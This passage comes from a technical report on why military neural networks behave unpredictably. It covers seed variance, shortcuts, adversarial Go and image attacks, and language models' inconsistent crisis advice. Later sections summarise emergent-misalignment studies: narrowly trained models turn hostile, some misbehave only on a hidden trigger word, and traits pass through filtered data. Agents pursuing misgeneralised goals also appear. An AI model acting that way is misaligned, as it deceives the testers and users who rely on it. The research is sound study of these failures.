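Accuracy fell steeply, and on some tests the drop varied between copies. Among copies of the standard networks, the spread in accuracy was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the results follow a bell curve, about one in seven pairs of copies would differ by more than five points on pixelated images, even though their scores on ordinary images were almost equal.

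D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. Many possible rules fit the training data and do well on the ordinary test, and the seed determines which one a network learns. The munition's makers could train 50 networks and keep the one that does best on blurred images, but this would help only with blur. The researchers found no clear relation between a network's result on one kind of damage and its result on another.

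The ObjectNet results also show that average accuracy can be predictable when individual labels are not. The standard networks' accuracies were within a fraction of a point of each other, so measuring one copy would have predicted another's accuracy almost exactly, yet two typical copies gave different labels to 51% of the images. The larger networks disagreed on 25% of the images, so better training reduced the problem but did not remove it. A new version of a weapon may therefore attack different vehicles from the old one, even if both have the same test score.

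Seeds also mattered in an experiment five years later that was much closer to weapons. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise ten types of military vehicle in radar images. They trained on simulated images, because real ones are expensive to collect, and tested on real ones. Fifty networks with different random starting weights identified between 73% and 92% of the real images correctly. Without testing a network, a user could not have known whether it would mislabel about one vehicle in four or one in twelve.

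Even that range is too favorable, because the researchers added random noise to the training images and chose the amount that worked best on these same real images. Without noise, the networks got only 11% to 26% right, when guessing would get 10%. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that field trials can lead to the same kind of tuning. In their example, engineers train a weapon on data from many climates but keep adjusting it based on trials in temperate Europe. It may then do worse in the tropics, even though its training data covered them.

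### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not part of the object. D'Amour and colleagues describe a 2019 study of a network that diagnosed skin cancer and relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. This shortcut raises the network's score on similar photographs, which also contain the marks, but the marks would be missing if the network were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

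The ink marks conveyed a doctor's opinion, so the network with the best test score had to use them, and trying more seeds would not have helped. In other cases a network can score well with or without a shortcut, and the seed affects how strongly the network uses it. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 versions of a language network that rates how similar two sentences are. They checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. They then compared the difference between the two ratings with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions, although all of them did about equally well on the ordinary test.

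Desert sand in the munition's tank photographs could have the same effect as the ink, leading the network to identify tanks by the sand around them. Test photographs from the same places could not reveal this fault. Engineers could expose it by testing the network on photographs of tanks on grass and tractors on sand, but only if someone first suspected the sand.

### High scores for unfamiliar images

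The munition dives when its "tank" score stays above 0.9, as if the score measured how likely the label is to be right. The arithmetic of the last layer does not guarantee this. The network first computes a raw number for each of the five classes and then converts these numbers into scores:

*score for a class = e^(its raw number) / sum of e^(raw number) over all classes*

The scores always sum to 1 and no class means "none of these", so the network has to divide the score for a combine harvester among tank, carrier, truck, bus and tractor. If the raw number for "tank" is 4 and the other four are 0, the "tank" score is 54.6/58.6, or 0.93. If all the raw numbers double, it rises to 0.999. In a simple ReLU network with no constant terms, doubling every input value doubles the raw numbers, so the score can rise just because an input is more extreme. Real networks have constant terms and other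 features that complicate this, but nothing in the formula lowers the score when an image is strange.

Engineers can check whether a network is calibrated, meaning that its scores match its success rates. For example, labels with a score of 0.9 should be right nine times in ten. D'Amour and colleagues checked networks that detect diabetic eye disease, again identical except for the seed. Two of them had nearly the same calibration on images from the four camera types used in training, but clearly different calibration on images from a fifth type. Only 287 images came from the fifth type, but the result suggests that a threshold of 0.9 may need checking again whenever the munition gets a new sensor.

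Another approach is to add a separate detector for unfamiliar images. Rainey and colleagues tested one that looks at the values in the network's last hidden layer. It flags an image if these values lie farther from those of any training image than they do for 99% of familiar images. They report results for four of their radar networks:

| Images | Share flagged as unfamiliar | Accuracy of the labels |
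|---|---|---|
| Simulated radar with noise, as in training | 1–2% | High |
| Simulated radar without noise | 48–92% | High |
| Real radar, from similar angles | 16–32% | Lower |
| Real radar, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | Lower, but best in the network with the most flags |
| Photographs of household objects, or random noise | 100% | No correct label exists |

The detector recognised anything that was not a radar image. Among radar images, its flags did not predict which labels would be wrong. A weapon that held fire on every flagged image would have rejected many that it labelled correctly. It would also have accepted more than two-thirds of the real images from similar angles, where it made more mistakes.

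### Skilled behaviour towards the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, earning points for results that its designers want. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right.

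The agents learned to finish the levels. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. "Goal" here describes the agents' behaviour, which fits the rule "go right" better than "get the coin". Both rules earned the same points in training, so the researchers could not tell from the training score which one an agent had learned.

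Knowing the reward was again a poor guide to behaviour in a second game. Agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, so the designers never had to decide whether the goal was the colour or the shape. When the researchers then offered a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape.

More varied training can help a lot. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could later handle coins placed anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the corner of a maze, and those agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese was spread over a fairly large area during training. No single amount of variety is enough for every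 task, and designers have to know what to vary.

These are small games, and the makers of a weapon would surely vary the target's position in training, but they could miss less obvious patterns. If a simulator happened to place every enemy radar on a hill, a munition trained in it might fly expertly to hilltops with no radar, and its skill at avoiding air defences would make the mistake worse.

### Strong Go programs that lose to weak opponents

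The best programs for the board game Go play far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest one available to the public. They trained a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting.

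The program that beat KataGo loses to amateurs. It steers the game towards unusual positions in which KataGo's stones form a large ring, and KataGo then fails to save the ring from capture. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it searched 10 million positions before each move. Human experts learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

The attack worked because KataGo was predictable. The attacking program planned its moves by running KataGo's network to predict its replies. KataGo's developers could have done the same, but they did not know which positions to try. A frozen network is therefore easiest to predict for someone who has a copy and can choose its inputs, and in a war this may be the enemy.

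Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They measured how each defended program did against attacks that were already known, and against opponents newly trained to beat it:

| Defence | Against known attacks | Against newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions, by KataGo's developer | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost 91% of games to a new trick; a later version lost 56% to a new ring attack, even with very deep search |
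| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Lost only a few percent of games | Lost 81% to an opponent that took under 5% of the defender's computing power to train |
| A different type of network, called a transformer | Still lost to the original ring attack | Also lost reliably |

After the nine rounds, the defences had increased the computing power needed to develop ring attacks against deep search, and the final attacker of the series won only 42% of games at the deepest setting. But training against one ring did not protect the program from slightly different rings, which a human beginner can learn to handle.

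Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should be an easy case for defence because the rules are fixed and an opponent has few legal moves. On a battlefield, though, the attacker faces difficulties that a Go player does not. An enemy who captured an intact munition could practise against its network, but would then have to arrange real objects in real weather, whereas a Go player can put each stone exactly where it is needed.

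### Deceiving target recognition

Image classifiers have the same weakness. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes experiments in which small changes to images made networks label school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. A person would not make these mistakes. Most such experiments alter stored images, which is easier than controlling what a moving camera records, but researchers have also made a system misread a real stop sign as a speed limit sign.

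Amoroso and colleagues conclude that a weapon may be predictable in every test and suddenly become unpredictable when an enemy interferes with it. They want a human to check targets as a safeguard. This could work against changes that fool the network but not a person, as long as the person sees the image in time and does not simply trust the network's label.

Keeping the network secret may also help. Using a simplified mathematical model, D'Amour and colleagues calculated that a small shift in the inputs, aimed at one network, would triple that network's error but hardly affect another trained with different random numbers. An enemy who did not know which network a munition carried might have to guess. But secrecy will not always be enough, because many networks share some weaknesses. The ring attack also worked on at least five other strong Go programs, according to the project's website,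 *Adversarial policies in Go*.

### Language models in the same crisis

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, also involve chance. Given the same text, a frozen model computes essentially the same probabilities for the next word, but the surrounding software usually picks the word at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely word. Several armed forces have tested such models as planning aids. In the experiments below, the models advised or played national leaders, which is a very different task from steering a munition.

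In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five language models a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. They collected 20 written recommendations in each simulation and used software to compare the meaning of every pair. Each model's recommendations differed by far more than a change of wording would explain. At temperature zero, which turns off random sampling, rephrasing the question without changing its meaning still changed the advice, and in most models it did so more than random sampling had. This setting therefore does not make the advice predictable, since two officers will rarely describe a situation in the same words.

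The largest and newest study is Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, which became 9,514 questions once the researchers had filled in different countries and added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each question five times, at temperature 1, by choosing from a list of options. On questions about escalation in a crisis:

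- All five answers agreed on 43% of questions, from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini.
- On 24% of questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.
- On 11% of questions, it chose no escalation at all in one run and a nuclear option in another.

The researchers shuffled the order of the options between runs, which may explain some of the disagreement, although the models only slightly favored particular positions in the list. On whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, the five answers agreed 99% of the time. The answers therefore varied more on some questions than on others, and they varied most where the options were most evenly balanced, most numerous, or both. The study has no human answers, so it cannot show whether experts would be more consistent.

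The averages had clear patterns. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of answers on escalation were nuclear threats or strikes, and strikes alone stayed below 2% for every model. The average share of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Someone with these figures could forecast roughly how many nuclear threats a model would recommend in 1,000 crises, but often could not say what it would recommend in the next one. Consistency also did not imply restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and recommended nuclear strikes most often.

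Longer simulations give mixed results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier wargame in which models ran eight countries for 14 simulated days and escalated without any predictable pattern. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three newer models played 21 nuclear crisis games against each other and themselves, and showed some regularities. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, the models sometimes reduced their violence under pressure but never made concessions or withdrew.

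### Forecasting average performance

Performance in new conditions is often easier to forecast than these failures suggest. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the accuracy of many networks in old and new conditions, using data that included satellite images and wildlife-camera photographs. Networks that were more accurate in the old conditions were nearly always more accurate in the new ones, and a graph of new accuracy against old accuracy put the networks close to a straight line. This held across different designs, training times and amounts of training data.

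Engineers can use such a line to forecast a network's accuracy. Suppose one network gets 80% on summer photographs and 60% on snowy ones, and another gets 90% and 75%. A straight line through these two points gives a forecast of 69% in snow for a third network that gets 86% in summer. In practice engineers would use many networks, and they would need labelled photographs of snow to draw the line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of networks give the same answer tends to follow a very similar one. Engineers can measure agreement without labels, so an army with drone footage of a new front could estimate its network's accuracy there before anyone had identified the vehicles.

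The underspecification experiment fits this pattern, since the larger network beat the standard one in every row of the table. But the line gives the same forecast for all copies with the same ordinary accuracy, so it can't be used to identify which ones will do badly on pixelated images. A line can also be steep or low, and the performance it reliably predicts may be poor.

The relation is weaker for some kinds of change. Miller and colleagues found exceptions with some artificial image damage and with images of tissue from different hospitals. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) measured how closely accuracy on the standard ImageNet test tracked accuracy on other collections. The correlation (where 1 is a perfect line) was 0.99 for two collections very similar to the original, but about 0.6 for sketches, artistic renditions and photographs selected because networks tend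 to misclassify them. An enemy using decoys is likely to create conditions more like the last group.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that networks with better test scores may do worse in new conditions if the training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features. Methods that forecast accuracy without labels can also fail. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, one method ranked most networks wrongly on a difficult image collection, though it did pick out the best ones. A forecast of average accuracy is therefore most trustworthy when someone has already checked the method on a similar change in conditions.

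### Forecasting a single result

A network's average accuracy doesn't show which cases it will get wrong. If a network is right 80% of the time, a forecast based on that average is 80% for every image, whether it shows a tank in full sun or a partly visible tank in fog. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to make more specific forecasts for language models. They used a language model to rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science each question demands, and added a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

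The method compares what a question demands with what a model can do. If a model's ability in logical reasoning is 2 and a question demands 4, the model will probably fail, however well it does on other scales. The researchers trained a simple forecasting program for each of 15 language models, using the ratings and the model's record of right and wrong answers. Each program then estimated its model's probability of success on questions the program had not seen.

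To judge these forecasts, take one question that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, both at random. The measure, called AUROC, is the chance that the program had given the correct one the higher probability. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does using the average alone, since every question then gets the same forecast. The results, averaged over the 15 models with more weight for the more accurate ones, were:

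| Questions to forecast | AUROC | Average gap between forecast and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks left out of the program's training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 4 points |

The study, published in *Nature* in April 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026), is clear evidence that individual results are partly predictable, even on unfamiliar tasks. But on new benchmarks the program still ranked about one pair in four in the wrong order. The forecasts also got worse fastest for models that reason step by step before answering, as today's strongest models do. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of varied and very hard questions and expect better data to help.

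The study included no tests on images or against an opponent. For the munition, engineers might rate each view by distance, haze and how much of the vehicle is visible, then learn which combinations lead to mistakes. The software could then call off a dive when it predicts poor performance. The method would help least with a shortcut or a decoy, because a clear, close view of a tractor on sand would rate as easy on every scale the engineers had chosen.

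## Experiments on systems that are retrained or keep learning

If the munition keeps failing to recognise tanks with improvised cage armour, its makers will want to retrain the network on pictures of these tanks. The new version will probably recognise them better. It may also label other vehicles differently, even vehicles that aren't in the new pictures, because the network uses the same weights for every image.

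### How new pictures change old labels

A toy detector with two weights is enough to show the effect. It measures how clearly an image shows caterpillar tracks and how strongly it shows parallel bars, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It then computes

*tank score = track weight × tracks + bar weight × bars*

and reports a tank if the score is above 1. In the old version the track weight is 2 and the bar weight is 0, so bars make no difference. The detector misses a caged tank because the cage hides most of the tracks.

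The makers now train it on a picture of a caged tank, in which the tracks have a strength of 0.3 and the bars have a strength of 1. Training raises each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature. If the total increase is 0.8 times that strength, the track weight rises from 2 to 2.24 and the bar weight rises from 0 to 0.8.

| Vehicle | Tracks | Bars | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
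| Ordinary tank | 0.9 | 0 | 1.80 | 2.02 |
| Tank in cage armour | 0.3 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| Cattle truck with slatted sides | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.02 |

The update works, but the detector now also reports the cattle truck as a tank, although the training pictures included no cattle trucks. Adding some would fix this, but only if someone thought to do it. A real network has far more weights and can often learn the new case without getting the old one wrong, but only a test can show whether it has.

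### An update from 95% to 96%

Suppose the old version labels 9,500 of 10,000 test photographs correctly and the new version 9,600. The new version makes 400 mistakes. They may all be mistakes that the old version made too, or they may all be new:

| Overlap between the two versions' mistakes | Old mistakes corrected | Photographs newly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 100 | 0 |
| What chance alone would give | 480 | 380 |
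| None | 500 | 400 |

So anything from none to 4% of all cases may be newly wrong, and the two accuracy figures are the same in every row. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these cases negative flips:

*negative flip rate = cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ all cases*

A new test restores the margin of error for average accuracy, but it doesn't show whether what people knew about particular cases still holds. Troops may have learned over months that the munition does not target buses, and all 400 new mistakes could involve buses. Engineers can easily check for this by running both versions on the same stored photographs and listing every label that changed, but the list covers only the kinds of vehicle and weather in those photographs.

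### How often negative flips occur

Yan and colleagues measured negative flips on ImageNet photographs after several kinds of change:

| Change | Old error | New error | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design and data, trained again | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Larger network | 30.2% | 25.9% | 4.9% |
| Twice as many training photographs per class | 28.6% | 23.7% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 classes instead of 500, tested on the original 500 | 19.3% | 23.7% | 8.1% |

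Doubling the number of training photographs is the change most like a routine update. It corrected wrong answers in about 9% of all cases and made right answers wrong in 4%, for a net gain of 5 points. Adding classes made the network worse at recognizing the old ones, partly because it had more labels to confuse them with. The munition's makers would face the same problem if they added a sixth class for combine harvesters. Starting from the old weights instead of random ones did not get rid of the flips.

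When the researchers trained the same design twice, the two networks still had only about 30% of the flips they would have had if their errors were unrelated. At that ratio, the munition's update would cause about 116 new errors on the 10,000 photographs, rather than 380.

Engineers can reduce the number of newly wrong cases further. Yan and colleagues penalized the new network during training when its outputs differed from the old one's, with extra weight on examples the old network had got right. This cut newly wrong cases from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the overall error rose by only 0.2 points. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks cut newly wrong cases to 1.7%, but that takes about 16 times the computing power, which a small munition may not have.

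Updated language models also fail on some cases that earlier versions got right, which are called negative flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60% for some updates, but the highest rates should be read with care because on tasks such as summarising a dialogue, any small drop in a continuous score counts as a flip. Updates with smaller gains caused more flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of small open models, each more accurate on average than the last. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those.

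Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would flip. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the old version's uncertainty predicted fairly well which answers an update would spoil, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84, but on the programming problems the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Other signals helped in some updates and not in others. Sending the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old version brought a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they highlight.

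A munition could carry both versions and dive only when both detect a tank. That would block every false alarm the update introduced. It would also block dives on caged tanks, which the old version misses and the update was meant to recognise.

### Forgetting

Negative flips are scattered losses. If engineers train only on the new pictures, a network can lose an entire ability, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) demonstrated it with images of handwritten digits, whose pixels the researchers scrambled in a different fixed way for each new task. A network that learned the tasks one after another lost its skill at the first. The remedy they proposed adds a penalty to the training error:

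*penalty = strength × sum over all weights of [importance for the old task × (change in weight)²]*

The penalty lets weights that matter little to the old task change freely while keeping the important ones near their old values. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in a paper with the same title and confirmed that the penalty greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

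Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) give a much more military example in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*. They trained a network to find drones in thermal images, using three public collections in turn. After training on the second, the network kept 95% of its original score on the first. The third collection consisted almost entirely of tiny and small drones, with no large ones, as might happen if an enemy switched to smaller drones or flew them farther away. After ordinary training on this collection, the network lost 90% of its original score on the first. Its detection of large drones fell almost to zero within one pass through the new data.

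The update had hardly changed the weights. The old and new versions scored 0.987 on a measure where 1 means that two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction. An inspector who judged the update by how much the weights had changed would have approved it.

Mixing 300 older pictures of drones of all sizes into the last stage cut the loss from 90% to 46% or 33%, depending on how the researchers chose the pictures. They ran each test only once, so the figures are rough. But it is well established that engineers can avoid most forgetting by keeping the old pictures and training on old and new together. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) still found a high rate of negative flips when the training set included all the old data.

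Large language models now forget less than the older experiments suggest. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models before and after further training, question by question, and corrected for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models tended to forget less. Models trained to follow instructions improved at mathematics but forgot most on questions about culture and general knowledge, a difference that an overall average would hide. Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in how models answered. Models trained on programming sometimes answered a plain question and then went on to write code, which made the answer hard to extract.

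### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network that trains for long enough may also become worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave networks a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet picture, such as cats and houses. On early tasks, the networks reached up to 88% accuracy on new pictures. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

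The researchers found a more abrupt failure in a simulated robot with ant-like legs, which learned to walk by trial and error. Its surroundings did not change. With a widely used learning method, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, so testers who had watched only those first 3 million steps would have seen it only improve. After 20 million steps, it failed in every attempt. Most of the network's units had stopped contributing.

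Dohare and colleagues avoided this failure and kept networks learning by continually resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values. A penalty on large weights also helped in many cases. Random resets make a system harder to reproduce, because two copies that receive identical data will become different unless someone records the random numbers.

A munition that flies once for 40 minutes is unlikely to run into this problem. It matters more for a reusable drone that learns over many missions, or for a network whose makers keep training the same weights for years. Developers can avoid it by occasionally retraining from scratch, which Dohare and colleagues say is the usual practice when there is a lot of new data. However, retraining from scratch causes negative flips, where the new network gets wrong some inputs that the old one got right.

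### Narrow training with broad effects

In the examples so far, new training damaged skills close to the ones it was meant to improve. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found changes in behaviour unrelated to the training task. They further trained GPT-4o, at the time one of OpenAI's main chatbot models, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without comment.

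The model learned to write insecure code and did so more than 80% of the time. It also began to give hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were like this, compared with none before the training. The share was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

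In control experiments, the effect did not appear when the model was trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a lesson on security. The flawed code alone therefore cannot be the cause. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers. They also trained versions that misbehaved only if the question contained a particular word, and a tester who did not know the word would have found nothing wrong.

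In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later found that emergent misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal activity before the narrow training, so an engineer might get some indication beforehand of which questions to test.

Inspecting the training data may give no warning that a model will become misaligned. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers generated sequences of numbers with a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, although its training data would have looked harmless to a person reading it.

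All these experiments used language models, and they give no reason to expect a similar effect in an image classifier retrained on pictures of caged tanks. They are more relevant to the language models that armed forces have tried as planning aids. If a military staff trained such a model further on its own reports, testing how well it wrote reports would not show whether its advice in a crisis had changed.

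### When a system selects its own training data

In the examples so far, people chose the training data, but a system that learns from its own missions partly determines its own data, because it records only the places it visits. Suppose equal numbers of tanks are on the roads and in the woods. On the first day the munitions search both equally and, by luck, find six tanks on the roads and four in the woods. If the software then sends 60% of the next day's flights over the roads, about 60% of the finds will again be there, which will seem to confirm the first day's result. If it instead sends every flight over the roads, it will find no more tanks in the woods and will get no data that could correct the error.

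Labels can go wrong in the same way. After the munition dives on a target, a second drone may film the wreck and establish what it hit. Nobody films the vehicles the munition passed by, so the makers learn about its false alarms but not about the tanks it missed. If the munition learns from its own confident labels, each confident mistake becomes training data for the next flight.

Such loops make behaviour depend on the order of events. Two units with identical munitions could end up with weapons that behave differently because one unit happened to start on a road. The remedy is to keep sending some flights to places chosen at random and to have people label a random sample of everything the cameras record. Both take flights and time that an army at war may not want to give up.

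An enemy who controls what passes in front of the cameras can also influence the next version of the network, without touching its software. Decoys that fool a frozen network make the attacker waste some munitions. If the makers then train on the footage with the wrong labels, the mistake spreads to every munition that receives the update. Makers can defend themselves by checking labels, limiting how much any one source contributes, and testing each version on photographs that the enemy could not have influenced. These measures work best against crude interference and are weaker against a hidden trigger like the one in Betley and colleagues' experiment, which shows up only when a test happens to include it.

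### Limiting what can change in flight

Some systems do learn during use and come with a mathematical guarantee. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, built a drone controller that learns to compensate for wind. They trained a neural network on 12 minutes of flight data from six wind conditions and then froze it. In flight, the controller adjusts only a short list of numbers, the coefficients *a*, which mix the network's outputs *φ*:

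*estimated wind force = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …*

The controller compares the drone's position with the planned path and the estimated force with the measured force, then adjusts the coefficients to reduce both errors. Because the coefficients enter the formula simply, the researchers could prove that the errors shrink quickly to within a margin that depends on how imperfect the network is. In winds of up to 43.6 km/h, the drone strayed from its path 66% less on average than with a standard nonlinear controller, and 35% less than with the better of two advanced adaptive controllers. O'Connell and colleagues warn that adjusting the whole network in flight could make its outputs unpredictable and the drone unstable.

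NASA had earlier let a small neural network's weights change during flight in a piloted, modified F-15 fighter. The network was meant to help the pilot after damage to the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* describes flights in which the control system froze one of the two horizontal tail surfaces, so that pulling back on the stick also rolled the aircraft. The network adjusted its weights 80 times a second to restore the normal response.

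NASA limited how the network could learn and the flight conditions in which it could be used. The network ignored errors below a set size, so that it did not keep adapting to trivial ones, and no weight could grow beyond a fixed value. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) cites a proof that the weights and the tracking error stay bounded. It also lists limits on speed, altitude, angles and acceleration. If the aircraft crossed any of these, it automatically went back to its conventional control software.

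The learning stayed within its limits, but the results were mixed. The network improved the aircraft's pitch response but also seemed to promote a rolling oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's movements keep each other going. The pilots' ratings showed no consistent benefit. The proof was correct, but it did not cover whether pilots would find the aircraft pleasant to fly. The pilots were also learning, which complicated the results. Without noticing, a pilot had begun to push the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes point out that this linked pitch and roll in the data and could have affected what the network learned, creating a small feedback loop between pilot and machine. NASA later flew a redesigned controller that performed significantly better.

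### Why target selection is harder to limit

The drone's sensors provide continuous feedback, showing within a fraction of a second whether it is where it should be. A munition has no such feedback after it labels a vehicle.

Engineers can also specify good flying, as a planned path or a desired response to the stick, but they cannot specify what a tank looks like. Flight errors are a matter of degree, and a drone that drifts ten centimetres off its path can return to it. In a target classifier, a small change in one weight can push the score for a cattle truck over the attack threshold, and the munition cannot undo the attack. An enemy can also study the classifier and look for its weaknesses, a problem that wind does not pose for a flight controller.

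Researchers have nevertheless borrowed the idea of freezing most of the network. *IncSAR* (Karantaidis, Pantsios and colleagues, 2024), which received money from the European Defence Fund, describes a system that learns to recognise new types of target in radar images. The system's networks stay frozen after the initial training. For each new type, it stores a typical pattern of the networks' outputs, and it labels an image according to the stored patterns the image matches best. On a standard collection of radar images, accuracy averaged 99.63% and fell by only 0.33% as the researchers added types.

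This largely solves forgetting on that collection, but it does not provide a guarantee like the drone's. Images that used to match an old pattern can still match a new one instead, as the cattle truck matched the bars, and the experiment did not include an enemy trying to cause this.

A stricter limit is possible because a munition, like the F-15, has a safe fallback. The munition can refrain from attacking, so designers could let the part that learns in flight cancel a dive but never start one. For any given vehicle, the munition would attack only if the frozen, tested network had also approved, so no update in flight could add a new kind of target. The learning could still make the weapon useless, and an enemy might try to teach it to hold fire. The munition would also fly on after each cancelled dive and encounter vehicles that it would otherwise never have seen.

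### Which models keep learning in 2026

Most models in civilian use do not learn while they work. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, write that the vast majority of deployed systems have fixed weights, including all widely known language models, and that they know of no exception among these language models. Dohare and colleagues give the practical reason that simply continuing to train a model on new data usually has either too large or too small an effect. Chatbots that remember a user's earlier conversations generally do so by storing text, which is retained state. Their behaviour changes between versions because the developer has trained a new model.

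Newer examples of continual learning come from narrower fields. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of data from the engineering company Bosch, where prediction models must handle new product configurations without forgetting earlier ones. Across 25 configurations, it reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with other methods. In June 2026, MVTec announced a continual-learning feature for software used with factory cameras, according to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026). Factories are a favourable setting because products change on known dates and an inspector can check parts the software rejects.

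Systems that learn in less orderly surroundings are still at the research stage. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a network that predicts the results of a robot's actions and corrects itself while the robot is planning, for instance when an object turns out to be lighter than expected. Like the wind-compensating drone, the robot can soon compare its prediction with what happened.

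## Experiments on explanations of what a network does

When the munition's updated network labels a cattle truck as a tank, its makers will want to know why. Researchers have developed several methods for explaining a network's output, and have tested whether the explanations are true and whether they help people make better decisions.

### What each method explains

The toy detector is simple enough to try some of the methods on. After its update, its weights are 2.24 for tracks and 0.8 for bars. The caged tank, with tracks at 0.3 and bars at 1, scores 0.67 + 0.80 = 1.47, above the threshold of 1.

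A heat map colours an image to show which pixels influenced a score most. The simplest version, the gradient, measures how steeply the score would rise if each input rose slightly. For the toy detector these slopes are simply the weights, 2.24 for tracks and 0.8 for bars. Another common version multiplies each slope by the strength of the input, which gives 0.67 for tracks and 0.80 for bars. Both maps are correct, but the first highlights tracks because the score is most sensitive to them, while the second highlights bars because they contributed most to the score. An analyst who doesn't know which method produced a map can easily misread it.

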